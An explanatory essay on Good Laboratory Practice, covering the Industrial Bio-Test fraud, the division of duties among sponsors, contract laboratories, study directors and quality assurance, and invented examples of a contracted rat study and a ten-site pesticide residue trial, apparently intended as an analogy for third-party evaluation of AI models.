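# Sponsors, contract laboratories and multi-site studies under Good Laboratory Practice, and what they suggest for outside evaluation of AI models

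## Who does what in a Good Laboratory Practice study

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a set of rules on how laboratories organize, run, record and report the safety studies that companies send to regulators. It covers drugs, pesticides, cosmetics, veterinary medicines, food and feed additives and industrial chemicals. The studies are non-clinical, meaning they use no human subjects. A laboratory may feed a substance to rats for two years, expose bacteria to it and look for mutations, or measure how much of a pesticide remains on a harvested crop. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, publishes the international version, the Principles of GLP. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own, older regulation.

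The OECD (2015) described the GLP Principles as a framework for the process a laboratory follows, whatever the substance or scientific approach. The Principles do not specify which test to run or what dose to give; separate test guidelines deal with methods. A laboratory can therefore run a badly conceived study in full compliance with GLP.

### Why regulators wanted rules

A regulator reads a two-year rat study after the animals have died. Repeating the work would take two more years and another set of animals, and for most products nobody will do it. In *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2016), a proposal to update the American rule, FDA said that such studies are the basis for letting a new medical product into its first trials in people. It also said that it had the resources for only a limited number of inspections, so it looks to sponsors and laboratory managers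 to help ensure that the data are reliable.

GLP gives a regulator a trail of records. If every weighing, dose and correction has a date and a name beside it, an inspector can visit the laboratory long after the study has ended and check the report against what the staff wrote down at the time. The OECD calls this traceability.

Until the mid-1970s, the authorities accepted most safety reports without question and trusted scientists to supply complete and unbiased data, according to RQA's *Development in the 1970s*, a training page on the history of GLP. The case of Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), a contract laboratory in Illinois and then the largest private testing laboratory in the United States, did the most to end that trust. Rosner and Markowitz (2023), in *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It*, put its output at about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35 to 40 percent of all tests done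 in the country's private laboratories.

Seaton (2017), an FDA scientist speaking in a personal capacity, recounted in *An Update on FDA's Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* how the agency found out about the problems at IBT. After the agency received a tip in 1975, a medical officer looked at IBT's data and found them "unbelievably clean". In a two-year study, no rat had developed cancer, although old laboratory rats commonly grow tumors even with no chemical in their feed. Inspectors went to the laboratory in April 1976. In one animal room, called "the Swamp", faulty nozzles kept up a continuous mist and the floor was at times under four inches of water. Some rats sat in a cold spray while others died of thirst. In another study, the staff had never collected the final blood and urine samples, and the tables for those results were blank in the draft but filled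 with numbers in the final report.

A laboratory assistant, Philip Smith, testified in court that the head of the toxicology laboratory, Paul Wright, made up rats' body weights "out of his head" for the weeks with no records. Animal caretakers reported that dead animals were replaced with live ones without any record of the change. Seaton reported that the FDA audited 867 studies and invalidated 618 of them. The affair cast doubt on the safety reviews of more than 200 pesticides, and manufacturers had to pay for many new tests.

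At least one of IBT's customers was complicit in its misconduct, which matters for how to divide duties between the party that pays and the party that tests. Wright had come to IBT from Monsanto, its largest customer, and went back there in 1972. Rosner and Markowitz document from internal papers that in 1975 IBT sent Monsanto a draft report describing one of the company's PCB products (PCBs are industrial insulating and plasticizing chemicals) as "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked for "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and IBT made the change. Both historians have served as expert witnesses against Monsanto in PCB lawsuits, so a reader may want to discount their broader account of the company's motives. The fraud convictions of Wright and two other men do not depend on that account. They came in August 1983, after a federal trial that centered on an antibacterial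 soap ingredient.

### From an American rule to an international one

The FDA proposed its GLP regulation in November 1976, seven months after the visit to IBT, and issued the final text in December 1978. The rule took effect in June 1979. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings* (1979), a collection of answers to questions from industry, cites one laboratory president's estimate that the cost of a long-term rat study had risen from about $80,000 to nearly $250,000 in three years, and that GLP accounted for half of the increase. The FDA had made no estimate of its own.

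FDA came to think that IBT was not typical. Its *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1984), a proposal to trim the rule, called the problems seen before 1976 the exception. Of the inspection reports the agency had evaluated since then, 72 percent showed few or no substantial departures from the rule, 23 percent showed minor to significant ones that the laboratory could correct voluntarily, and 4 percent showed major ones. These figures are good evidence that laboratories could comply, but weaker evidence about the years before 1976, because by the time of these inspections every laboratory knew that inspectors were coming.

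Other countries faced the same problem, with the added complication that a chemical made in one country is often sold in many others. An OECD expert group, set up in 1978 and led by the United States, started from the FDA's rules. The OECD adopted the resulting Principles in 1981 and revised them in 1997. The revised text (OECD, 1998) is still in force, and the European Union copied it into its own law through *Commission Directive 1999/11/EC* (European Commission, 1999).

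The 1981 Principles were an annex to a trade agreement, the mutual acceptance of data. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical under the OECD's test guidelines and under GLP, regulators in all the other member countries must accept the data for their own assessments. The OECD lists seven non-members that have joined on the same terms: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. The OECD's *Testing of chemicals* estimates that the system and related OECD tools save more than €309 million a year. Repeating fewer tests also reduces the number of animals used.

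"Accept" here means only that a regulator that receives a compliant study cannot ask for it to be repeated. The regulator can still interpret the results differently from the company, demand more tests if the results are confusing, and keep the product off its market.

The arrangement works only if each country trusts the others' inspectors. Since 1989 the OECD has required members that do GLP testing to run a national program of laboratory inspections and study audits. According to the OECD, countries don't have to accept data from a place unless its monitoring program has been evaluated. Two or three inspectors from other countries normally visit each national program once every ten years and watch it carry out a full inspection. A Canadian regulator reviewing an Indian study is therefore relying on Indian inspectors and on the few foreign inspectors who have watched them work.

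### The people and organizations

The sponsor is the body that commissions, supports or submits a study, usually the company that wants to sell the product. The FDA considers whoever submits the study ultimately responsible for its quality. The thing under study is called the test item.

The sponsor may use its own laboratory or hire a contract research organization (CRO), a company that runs studies for a fee. Both arrangements have always been common. When the FDA counted the American laboratories on its inspection list in the early 1980s, it found 174 contractors and 165 laboratories belonging to sponsors. The rest belonged to universities and government. GLP applies equally to all of them. A sponsor's own toxicologists have at least as much reason to please the sponsor as a contractor does, so the risk of crimes like IBT's is not limited to contract laboratories.

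The test facility is the people, premises and equipment needed to carry out the study. When several places share the work, the OECD's definition includes all of them. It is simpler to use the term only for the place where the study director works and to call the others test sites. Each test site may have a principal investigator to oversee its part of the work.

Test facility management means the people formally responsible for running the facility. They hire and train the staff, keep the equipment fit for use, and approve the standard operating procedures, which are the written instructions for routine tasks such as calibrating a balance or labeling a sample. They also appoint a study director for each study before it begins.

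Each GLP study has one study director, whom the OECD text calls "the single point of study control". The director is responsible for the conduct of the whole study and for its final report. Asked in 1979 whether a study could have two directors at the same time, the FDA said no. A deputy may stand in during a vacation. A study split between companies still has only one director. In the FDA's example, a company hires a second firm to implant a material in animals and recover the tissues, then does the analysis itself. Both companies count as testing facilities, but the first appoints the study director, and the second firm's scientist contributes a report.

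The study director's job is to make sure that the procedures will produce valid data and to judge how any departure from the plan has affected the study. The director does not have to watch every procedure, such as the weighing of each rat. By signing the final report, the director accepts responsibility for the validity of the data, so an inspector knows whom to ask if something later looks wrong.

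Quality assurance (QA) is the internal check. QA staff verify that the study plan contains the required information, inspect the work in progress, and compare the final report with the records. A long study can involve several hundred thousand observations, so the FDA expected QA staff to trace a random sample of the results rather than every number. QA staff report in writing to management and the study director.

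QA staff are independent of the study but not of the laboratory, since they answer to its management and are paid by it. The FDA even allowed a pharmacologist in the research division to head the QA unit, provided that the pharmacologist had no part in the studies under review. The FDA's policy in 1979 was not to look at QA's audit reports in routine inspections. In its current FAQ, the OECD says that inspectors may need to see such reports to check that QA is working, but warns them against using the reports as an easy way to find a laboratory's faults. This is presumably because QA staff would record less if they expected the government to read everything they wrote.

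Two kinds of public body have roles outside the study itself. The monitoring authority is the national body that inspects test facilities for GLP compliance and audits some of their studies. The receiving authority is the regulator that receives the finished study from the sponsor and assesses it. One agency can do both jobs, as the FDA does for American drugs. A monitoring authority's findings can lead to a laboratory being disqualified from regulatory testing. The FDA's (1978) regulation has a subpart on disqualifying testing facilities, and according to Seaton, the agency used it against the Coulston Foundation in 2003 after finding failures in management, quality assurance and study records.

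The monitoring authority inspects the facility and recognizes it, rather than each study, as compliant. Inspectors visit periodically and audit some of the studies, so many studies must reach a regulator without any government inspector having looked at them. Assurance for an individual study comes from a named study director's signature and a quality assurance (QA) statement, both produced inside the laboratory.

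### The documents

The study plan sets out the aims and methods before the work starts. It names the sponsor, the test facility, any test sites and the study director, describes the test item, the doses and the statistical methods, and lists the records to keep. The study officially begins on the day the study director signs the plan. After that, GLP distinguishes an amendment, which is an intended change that the study director must justify and sign, from a deviation, which is an unintended departure that staff must record and explain. This distinction stops a laboratory from claiming afterwards that an unintended departure was planned.

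Raw data are the original records of what people and instruments observed, such as notebook pages, printouts, photographs and computer files. Whoever enters a figure signs or initials it and adds the date. Anyone who corrects it must leave the old entry legible, give a reason, and sign and date the change. Wright could still have invented body weights under these rules, but somebody would also have had to forge each original record and put a name on it.

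The master schedule is the facility's running list of its GLP studies and their status. Management uses it to see whether anyone has too much work. Inspectors can also use it to learn of studies that the sponsor never submitted, because the FDA says the list must include studies whose data the agency has not yet received. The FDA also says that dates alone are not enough to show a study's status. A suitable entry might record that a study stopped early, and why.

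The final report presents the methods and results, and the study is complete on the day the study director signs it. It is accompanied by a compliance statement, in which the study director declares how far the study followed GLP, including any respects in which it did not, and by a QA statement. The QA statement lists QA's inspections, the phases of the study they covered (defined activities such as preparing doses or examining tissues), and the dates when management and the study director received the results. QA also confirms there that the report reflects the raw data. The laboratory then archives the plan, the data and the report, along with samples of the test item from all but short studies. If the laboratory goes out of business with no successor, its archive passes to the sponsors.

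### The terms on the AI side

The parties in an outside evaluation of an AI model resemble those in a GLP study, though GLP does not apply to AI models and the comparison is only an analogy. A developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations on new models to test whether a model could do serious harm or help a person do it, for instance by planning a biological attack or breaking into a computer network. Some of this testing is done by an outside evaluator, also called a third-party evaluator or assessor, which may be a company, a nonprofit or a government institute. An evaluator runs the model inside a harness, the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let it carry out a task, and a poor harness can make a capable model look harmless. The developer itself writes the system card,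 which reports on the model's testing and safety and often summarizes what outside evaluators found. When a sponsor hires a contract laboratory for a GLP study, the person who signs the final report works for the laboratory.

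## A toxicity study placed with a contract laboratory

A company that hires a contract laboratory keeps some duties, even though the laboratory's study director signs the final report. The OECD advisory document *The Role and Responsibilities of the Sponsor* (1998) covers these duties in ten numbered paragraphs.

In this invented example, a chemical company wants to register a new solvent, and the regulator wants to know how swallowing it every day for three months affects an animal. The company has no animal laboratory, so it hires a CRO. The CRO will follow OECD Test Guideline 408, the 90-day oral study in rodents, which ICAPO (2025), a coalition of animal protection groups, listed among that year's updates. The laboratory will use 80 rats. Three groups will receive the solvent in corn oil at different doses, and a control group will receive only the oil.

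### Choosing the laboratory

The company first has to know the GLP rules, especially the duties they give the laboratory's management and study director. A purchasing department that treats the study like any other order may expect the laboratory to follow the company's instructions, which the study director can't always do under GLP.

Next, the company must make sure the laboratory can comply. The OECD warns that sponsors cannot rely solely on a laboratory's assurances. It suggests they look at the premises, equipment, written procedures and staff before the study, and again during it if the work is long and complex enough to justify another visit. The company can also ask the national monitoring authority about the laboratory's current status. According to the OECD's FAQ, many authorities publish details of the facilities in their programs, and some issue certificates, though the Principles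 don't require them.

The evidence of all this is a visit report and a copy of the authority's listing in the company's files. GLP does not require the company to keep either. A regulator who wanted to know years later how the company chose its laboratory would depend on the company having kept them.

The company must then tell the laboratory that this is a GLP study, and the contract is the natural place to do so. Laboratories can work under several quality standards at once, so if the company ordered only a "90-day rat study, 80 animals", the laboratory might run it as ordinary research, with no QA inspections and no entry in the master schedule. Nobody could fix that afterwards, because a QA inspector can observe work such as dose preparation only while it is happening.

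For studies meant for the FDA, this step is a legal requirement. FindLaw's *§ 21.58.10 Applicability to studies performed under grants and contracts* reproduces the FDA rule as it stood in January 2025. The rule requires a sponsor that uses a consulting laboratory, contractor or grantee for "an analysis or other service" to notify it that the service is part of a study that must comply with GLP. This duty extends beyond the main contract, so if the company separately hired a specialist to measure the solvent in the rats' blood, it would have to notify the specialist too. The OECD Principles have no equivalent, and the FDA (2004) left the OECD column blank at this point in a chart comparing the American and OECD texts.

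The sentence in the American regulation is binding, but a sponsor can satisfy it with a line in the purchase order and does not have to find out whether the contractor can do what that line specifies. The FDA's 2016 proposal would have required more of sponsors.

### Sending the solvent

The company makes the solvent and ships it to the laboratory, which at first has only the label to identify it. If the drum held the wrong chemical, the study would be worthless even if the staff recorded everything correctly. The 1997 revision of the OECD Principles therefore added a requirement that the sponsor and the laboratory together develop a way to verify the identity of a test item that the sponsor supplies.

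The Principles let the two parties choose the mechanism. Here, the company might send a certificate of analysis with the batch number and an infrared spectrum, a kind of chemical fingerprint. When the drum arrived, the laboratory would measure the spectrum of its contents and compare it with the company's. It would also record the date of receipt, the expiry date and the quantity.

Under GLP, characterizing a test item means establishing the purity, composition and stability of the batch as well as its identity. Either the company or the laboratory may do this, but if the company does, the final report should mention it. The report should also mention whether the company has kept the characterization data to itself, presumably because the composition is a trade secret. The OECD cautions that some countries may reject a study if the characterization did not follow GLP. In a later position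 paper on sponsors, the OECD (2020) added that incomplete information may amount to a critical deviation from GLP, and that the laboratory's management is responsible for making sure that the test item is fit for use. A laboratory that starts dosing before it receives the characterization data is therefore putting the company's study at risk.

When the solvent is mixed with corn oil, the laboratory needs to know that the mixture has the right concentration, that the solvent is evenly spread through it, and that it stays stable until use. Some test guidelines do not ask for these data, but the OECD's FAQ says that a study without them still departs from GLP, and that the study director has to report the departure and judge its effect. The laboratory must also account for the quantities it uses. If 20 kilograms arrived, 12 were recorded as used in dosing and 5 are still in the store, somebody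 has to find out what happened to the other 3. The rule on keeping a sample of each batch applies even if the company supplies the mixture ready to use.

The company should also tell the laboratory about any known risk the solvent poses to people or the environment, and about the protective measures staff should take. A safety data sheet would normally be enough. Under the Principles, study staff should take health precautions, but the technicians who handle the undiluted solvent cannot protect themselves against a hazard that only its manufacturer knows about.

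### Approving the plan

The study director prepares and signs the study plan, usually after much discussion with the company. The company must also approve the plan if the law of the country where the laboratory works requires it. The OECD explains that some countries have this requirement because of legal considerations about who is responsible for the validity of the data.

The United States is one of the countries that require the sponsor to approve the study plan, which Americans call a "protocol". According to FindLaw's *§ 21.58.120 Protocol*, the protocol must include the date the sponsor approved it and the study director's dated signature, but it doesn't need the sponsor's signature. Later changes require a written reason and the study director's dated signature, and the sponsor doesn't have to approve them. GLP would therefore allow an American study director to add a blood sample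 in week eight without asking the company, though the contract would probably give the company a say, since it would be paying for the extra work.

Approving the plan gives the company a proper way to influence the science before anyone has seen any results. The company knows more about the solvent than the laboratory does, and it may know that the regulator will want a particular measurement. If the company catches an omission at this stage, a few emails will fix it, but fixing it after the animals are dead may require another 80 rats.

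### During the study

Once dosing begins, the study director makes the decisions. The company's job is to communicate well with the study director, QA and the laboratory's management, and to visit if it thinks it needs to.

Suppose that in week six a technician gives the middle-dose group the high dose for one day. The technician records the mistake and reports it directly to the study director, who decides what to do about it, judges whether the group's results are still usable, and explains the matter in the final report. The company will hear about the mistake and may have an opinion, but the study director makes the assessment. The 1998 document contains no advice for a study director whose customer presses for a milder assessment. The OECD addressed that subject only in 2020.

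The company may also hire other firms directly for parts of the work, such as analyzing the dosing mixtures. The study director remains responsible for the whole study, including raw data from a firm the study director did not choose and does not pay. The OECD's *The Role and Responsibilities of the Study Director in GLP Studies* (1999) explains that one person is in charge because experience had shown that staff may otherwise receive conflicting instructions and carry out the study plan badly. The study director and QA staff should know whether each subcontractor complies with GLP. If one does not, the study director must disclose this in the final report.

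### The laboratory's own suppliers

The laboratory also buys services. One firm calibrates its balances, another hosts its data, and a third may run its electronic archive. Most of these firms have never had a GLP inspection.

Depending on the service, the OECD's FAQ allows a supplier to remain outside the national GLP program if it has a suitable quality system and the laboratory's management, with advice from QA, has verified that the system is acceptable. A calibration firm can qualify on these terms, but if a subcontractor runs part of the study outside GLP, the study director has to disclose its status. The laboratory's assessment records and the service agreement would show an inspector that management had checked the supplier. The OECD also treats an IT department elsewhere in the laboratory's own company as a supplier. If its staff validate a system that GLP studies depend on, the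 laboratory should hold records of their training in the relevant GLP procedures.

Some OECD test guidelines refer to free calculation software that laboratories can download from the OECD's website. The OECD has not validated these programs and does not guarantee their maintenance. A laboratory that uses one must decide whether the developer's validation is good enough for its own purposes and fill any gaps in that validation. If the laboratory modifies the program, it must validate the whole program.

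The company can also be a supplier, for instance if it lends the laboratory an instrument or sends a special reagent. The OECD expects the laboratory's management to check these items too and to keep the evidence. An instrument may need recalibrating after the journey, and heat may have spoiled a reagent.

### Who answers for the science and who submits it

At the end of the study, the laboratory finds heavier livers in the high-dose group and slight changes in the liver cells of the middle-dose group. The study director concludes that only the lowest dose had no harmful effect. The company's toxicologists think the changes in the middle-dose group are harmless.

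Under the OECD document, the study director has ultimate responsibility for the scientific validity of the study, and the sponsor does not share that responsibility. The sponsor is responsible for deciding, in light of the results, whether to submit the chemical for registration. The company cannot rewrite the study director's conclusion, but it can abandon the solvent, or apply for registration and argue in a separate commentary that the study director was too cautious.

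The study director's signature makes them responsible for the data under GLP. The OECD points out that national law determines whether they are legally liable for a false report.

An application for registration normally contains many studies. The company might combine the rat study with a mutation test from a second laboratory and a fish test from a third. Each study has its own director, who may know nothing about the other two. The company is therefore responsible for "the integrity of the assembled package of unaltered final reports". The OECD repeated this in 2020 for sponsors that split one complex study into several.

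Under the Principles, reformatting a report to suit a regulator's submission requirements does not count as altering it. A correction or addition needs a formal amendment, with a reason and the study director's dated signature. In an answer posted in August 2026, the OECD said an amendment should contain the original passage and the new one, a statement on GLP compliance for the changes, and a signed QA statement. If the study director has left, the laboratory appoints a new one to sign. The laboratory then promptly sends the amendment to the sponsor, who submits it to the regulator. The OECD expects the regulator to ask the sponsor for the amendment even if an audit requested by the regulator uncovered the error.

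So the party with money at stake delivers the report and every correction to it. The main protection against tampering is the signed original in the laboratory's archive, which an inspector can compare with the version the regulator received.

This protection is weaker against omission. The OECD does not define the "integrity" of a package or address a sponsor that leaves out a study. A company that commissioned two 90-day studies and submitted only the more favorable one would still be submitting an unaltered report. Other laws may forbid that. The FDA's GLP rule, an older edition of which is reproduced in the University of Georgia's *Nonclinical Laboratory Studies*, refers to duties to submit results under other statutes and regulations but does not create one itself. The missing study would at least appear on the laboratory's master schedule, where an inspector could find it.

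### Confidentiality and the archive

The company's contract with the laboratory will almost certainly contain a confidentiality clause. In a footnote, the OECD warns sponsors that monitoring authorities have access to "all data produced by a GLP compliance facility", regardless of the contract. If an inspector picks the solvent study from the master schedule and asks for the raw data, the laboratory cannot use the clause as a reason to refuse. This applies even if the company never submitted the study, so an official may still see the data on a solvent that the company quietly dropped after a bad result. The footnote covers only the monitoring authority and does not open the records to competitors or the public.

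The authority's power to override a contract has to come from national law, because a footnote in an advisory document cannot do this by itself. Under the American regulations reproduced by the University of Georgia, for example, a laboratory must let FDA staff inspect its facility and copy its study records, except for QA's findings. If the laboratory refuses, the FDA will not consider the study in support of an application. The sponsor would then lose a study that it had paid for, so sponsors have a good reason to write an exception for inspectors into their confidentiality clauses.

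The laboratory's management looks after the archived study records. If the laboratory closes without a successor and the company inherits the records, the company must arrange GLP-compliant storage for the plan, raw data, report, tissue specimens and solvent samples. A company without a laboratory would probably have to rent space from a commercial archive. If the material moves to another country, the OECD's FAQ advises informing the monitoring authorities in both countries.

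### Enforcing advice

Most of these duties are not in the Principles, because the experts who revised that text in 1995 and 1996 could not agree on whether it needed a separate section on sponsors or on what the section should contain. The foreword of the OECD's sponsor document describes this disagreement but does not give the reasons for it. The OECD's GLP panel then decided to advise the industry instead. A task group with members from eight countries met for two days in Lisbon in January 1997, and the panel endorsed the group's text that March. The text became the first "advisory document" in the OECD's GLP series. The United States, which already had a rule on contracted studies, was not in the task group.

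The difference matters because countries turn the Principles into law. *EPA vs OECD GLP* (Wilder, 2025) gives Britain's Good Laboratory Practice Regulations 1999 and the German Chemicals Act as examples. Adopting the Principles brings in the mechanism for verifying the test item, the sponsor's approval of the plan where national law requires it, and the transfer of the archive. It does not automatically bring in the sponsor's duties to know the rules, check the laboratory, tell it that the study is a GLP study, disclose hazards and keep the package of reports intact.

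Inspection has the same gap. Under the 1989 agreement among OECD members, national inspection programs cover laboratories and their studies, and the laboratory's management declares compliance. The agreement does not require members to inspect sponsors. An inspector would record a failure against the laboratory if it and the company had never agreed on a way to verify the solvent's identity, but would probably not find out if the company had never checked the laboratory at all.

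The main pressure on sponsors is therefore commercial. If a regulator rejects a bad study, the sponsor loses the fee and several months, so it has a strong incentive to choose a laboratory that passes inspections. That incentive is much weaker when sloppy work produces a result the sponsor likes and the faults are hard to see on paper. IBT's customers, for example, had little commercial reason to complain that its rats seemed suspiciously healthy.

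The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) goes further in its rule for safety tests that it requires under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals. The eCFR's *Good Laboratory Practice Standards*, current to July 2026, requires a submission to include either a statement that the study followed GLP or a detailed account of how it did not, and both the sponsor and the study director must sign it. Someone who submits a study they neither sponsored nor conducted may instead declare that they do not know whether it complied. If the test did not follow GLP, the sponsor itself has violated the Act and may face civil or criminal penalties. The EPA may also reject a non-compliant study as evidence that a chemical is safe but still use it as evidence of harm, so a sponsor cannot count on a breach of GLP to exclude an unwelcome result.

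If the solvent study fell under the EPA's rule, a failure by the contract laboratory could put the company itself in violation. The company would then protect itself by heeding the OECD's warning against relying on a laboratory's word. Elsewhere, the sponsor's share of responsibility is still vague. RQA's *OECD Training Material* (2026), a March notice about training slides on test items, places responsibility for implementing GLP on "the sponsor/test facility".

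## A pesticide trial run at ten sites

A laboratory can run a 90-day rat study in one building, but residue trials need several sites because the amount of pesticide left on a crop depends on the soil, the weather and local farming methods. Regulators use these trials to set maximum residue limits, the highest amounts of a pesticide that food may legally contain. According to the OECD's *Test No. 509 Crop Field Trial*, the trials can also show how fast the residue declines and help estimate how much of it people eat. The OECD accepts data from a single growing season if the trials cover a wide range of production areas and climates, so a company can avoid a second year of trials by working in many places during the same summer.

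In this second invented example, a company wants to sell a new fungicide for tomatoes. It hires a CRO in Germany, where the study director works, so the CRO's premises are the test facility. Eight field stations will grow and spray the tomatoes: two in Spain, two in Italy, and one each in France, Portugal, Greece and Morocco. They will send the fruit to the company's own laboratory in Switzerland, which will measure the residue. That makes ten sites in eight countries. A common arrangement has one site fewer because the analytical laboratory is the test facility and the fields are its test sites, as in Rajashekhar's lecture slides, *Good Laboratory Practices (GLP) Multi-Site & Field Studies*.

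Under GLP, all this is one study. The OECD (2002) set out the rules for multi-site studies in its Document No. 13, under which the parties should make clear to every site from the start that its work is part of a study controlled by the study director. The paperwork for the tomato trial adds up as follows.

| Requirement | Number in the tomato trial |
|---|---|
| Study plan | 1, naming all ten sites |
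| Study director | 1, in Germany |
| Final report | 1, with the data from every phase |
| Principal investigators | Up to 9, one for each test site |
| Written assurances of GLP compliance | 1 from each principal investigator |
| QA statements | 1 for the whole study, which includes or refers to those from the test sites |
| Master schedule entries | 10 |

The last line applies to any study with at least one principal investigator. Each site's entry lists the study's unique identification, the names of the study director and the local principal investigator, and the dates of the local phase. An inspector who visits the Portuguese station for another reason can therefore find the tomato trial on its schedule and trace it to Germany.

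### Where the principal investigator came from

The first GLP inspectors gained most of their experience in toxicology laboratories, because governments considered toxicology studies the most important for human health and had found most of the early problems there. The OECD's *The Application of the GLP Principles to Field Studies* (1999) describes how poorly that experience applied to field studies. A field station cannot control the weather, may rent its sprayer, and often has neighbors who spray their own crops.

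Experts from nine countries met in Vail, Colorado, in May 1991 to work out how GLP should apply to field studies. David Dull, who ran the EPA's program on laboratory data integrity, chaired the workshop. The workshop's 1992 document introduced the principal investigator, a person at a remote site who takes delegated responsibility for one phase of the study.

GLP makes one person, the study director, responsible for the whole study, but one person cannot supervise work in eight tomato fields that ripen in the same few weeks. Appointing a director for each field would have provided supervision but left nobody in charge of the whole study. GLP therefore needed the new role of principal investigator, who supervises the work on site on the study director's behalf.

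The 1997 revision of the Principles extended the role from field trials to every study with more than one site. Under the revised text, in the OECD's *Council Decision Amending Annex II to the Council Decision* (1998), only the study director can approve the study plan, its amendments and the final report, and the study director remains responsible for ensuring that the whole study follows GLP.

Document No. 13 came out of a workshop in Horley, England, in June 2001. The OECD noted that multi-site studies were by then becoming more common in toxicology too. A laboratory may lack the skill for one task and send it elsewhere, or a sponsor may want specimens back for its own chemists to analyze. A department can count as a test site even if the test facility is another department of the same organization. The document still stands, and the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment's list,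 *OECD Documents on Good Laboratory Practice*, shows no later one on multi-site studies, although the OECD updated the guidance on their quality assurance in 2022.

### Choosing the sites and the people

The company and the CRO should first ask whether they need so many sites, since each one adds to the risk that something will go wrong. The OECD suggests that they consider every candidate's expertise, GLP status, resources and commercial viability. Commercial viability matters because a field station could go bankrupt before it harvests the tomatoes.

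The CRO's management approves the choice of sites, and the study director should also make sure the sites are acceptable, visiting them if necessary. Each site's management then selects its principal investigator. Under the Principles, site management has nearly all the duties of the CRO's management, including training staff and maintaining equipment. It does not have the duties that would create a second center of control, such as appointing a study director.

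The study director may decide that a site does not need a principal investigator, for example because it is close enough to supervise directly. The study plan then names the people doing the work there, and the CRO's management arranges for either the site's QA staff or the CRO's to inspect the site. The OECD says that travel time, time zones and the need for interpreters may make direct supervision impractical. With eight fields in six countries, the director of the tomato trial would probably want all nine principal investigators.

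The study director sends them the plan in draft. Each of them can then confirm that their site can do the work, and a local expert can catch mistakes that are hard to see from Germany, such as a harvest date too early for the Portuguese variety. The OECD advises against fixed dates in field studies. A plan can instead schedule spraying for when the crop reaches a certain growth stage, and give only approximate dates.

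Each principal investigator must agree in writing to follow the plan and GLP, and can do so by signing the plan. If the study director issues translations of the plan, the original must mention them, every version must identify the original language, and someone must check that the translations are accurate and complete. The study director can delegate this check to a language expert but should document the delegation.

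If the principal investigator in Portugal resigns halfway through the season, the station's management appoints a successor, consulting the study director, the CRO and the company where necessary. The study director then amends the plan to name the successor. The successor should also assess whether the work done so far complied with GLP, because otherwise nobody at the station could give the study director an assurance covering the whole phase. This can be awkward, since the successor did not see the first spraying and must rely on the records.

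Field stations also hire seasonal workers. GLP requires records of the qualifications and training of anyone who writes down data or does relevant work unsupervised. A student who pulls weeds while supervised by a trained technician does not need these records.

### Staying in touch

The study director learns nearly everything about the fields from other people, so the OECD recommends testing telephone numbers and e-mail addresses before the work starts and considering signal strength at rural stations. The parties should agree in writing on how they will communicate. The study director should deal with each principal investigator directly, using an intermediary, such as an interpreter, only when it is unavoidable.

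Commercial interests can limit the sharing of information. The Italian stations may work for the company's competitors and have promised them confidentiality, or the company may prefer not to tell the stations much about its product. The OECD holds that neither commercial agreements nor the preferences of the groups involved should stop them from sharing information that the study needs.

The study director signs for the validity of all the data in the final report, including data from fields he or she may never have visited. The OECD allows the accompanying statement on GLP compliance to rest partly on written assurances from the principal investigators. The director therefore knows the work less well than he or she would in a single laboratory, and the arrangement depends on the quality of the people at the sites. But an inspector who finds a false statement about the Greek field can identify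 both who made it and who relied on it.

### Ten sites and their quality assurance

QA staff in Germany cannot easily inspect a spraying in Morocco, and the Moroccan station's QA staff know nothing about the laboratory in Switzerland. The CRO's management therefore appoints a lead QA responsible for the whole study. According to the newest guidance on the subject, the OECD's *Advisory Document of the Working Party on Good Laboratory Practice* (2022), this is usually the CRO's own QA unit.

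QA staff at a test site check the parts of the plan that concern their site and inspect the work there, normally under their own procedures. They promptly send the results to the principal investigator, the site's management, the study director, the CRO's management and the lead QA. Because the study director receives the report at the same time as the principal investigator, the principal investigator cannot keep a bad inspection from the study director.

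QA staff at a site also carry out inspections that concern no particular study, such as checks of its freezers or training records. Reports of these inspections need to go to Germany only if the findings could compromise the tomato trial. For example, the study director would need to know if half the station's freezers had failed in June.

Two QA units can each assume that the other is checking something. The OECD therefore asks them to agree, before the experimental work begins, on who will verify the site's sections of the plan, who will inspect the work itself, and who will inspect the site's data and report. If the site writes no report of its own, they must also agree on who will check the passages about it in the final report.

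Weather makes field inspections harder to arrange. A QA inspector who travels to Portugal to watch Tuesday's spraying may find it postponed to Friday because of wind. The OECD therefore advises flexible procedures, and expects the study director and principal investigators to tell QA staff when an important activity is about to take place.

At the end, the lead QA inspects the final report and checks that it correctly incorporates the sites' contributions. To get its QA statement to the regulator, each site can either attach it to its part of the report or send it to the lead QA, who combines all the statements into one.

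### Whose procedures apply

All ten sites have written operating procedures, which will differ from site to site. The OECD recommends that staff at a test site follow that site's own procedures. Staff already know these, and a technician who has calibrated sprayers one way for ten years is likely to make mistakes when told to do it differently for a single study.

Sometimes the study director needs every site to do a task, such as sampling fruit, in the same way. The director can then require the site to use the CRO's procedure, but the plan must include this requirement and the site's management must accept it in writing. The CRO becomes responsible for sending out any new version during the study and making sure the old one is no longer used. The principal investigator makes sure the staff have only the current version, in a thoroughly checked translation.

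### From the field to the laboratory

The company ships the fungicide to eight fields, and the tomatoes go from there to Switzerland. For each field, the station keeps the shipping documents and writes down when the fungicide arrived and in what condition. It also keeps a log that accounts for all of the fungicide, including any it throws away or sends back.

The tomatoes are more vulnerable, because the laboratory is looking for traces. A few drops of concentrated fungicide on a sample bag could contain more of the chemical than the plants absorbed, so stations must not store the product in the same containers as the fruit. The IR-4 Project, an American program that runs residue trials, tells its field staff to use clean or gloved hands and clean tools and, if practical, to finish harvesting the untreated plot before they touch the treated one. It also tells them to make sure that every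 bag carries the correct field number, and to contact the study director if they cannot take the samples as prescribed.

The chain of custody must record who sent the samples, who received them and what condition they were in at each handover. If the fruit must stay frozen, the station might pack a temperature recorder in the box so that the laboratory can tell whether the fruit thawed and refroze in transit. When one truck carries samples from two studies, the senders must separate and label them well enough to prevent a mix-up. The study director coordinates the timing and makes sure that the principal investigators understand the procedure. Principal investigators need the study director's written permission to throw away any specimen during the study.

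The OECD recommends indelible ink for paper records but accepts that staff working in a field may have to use a pencil. They should then make a verified copy as soon as they can and record why they used the pencil.

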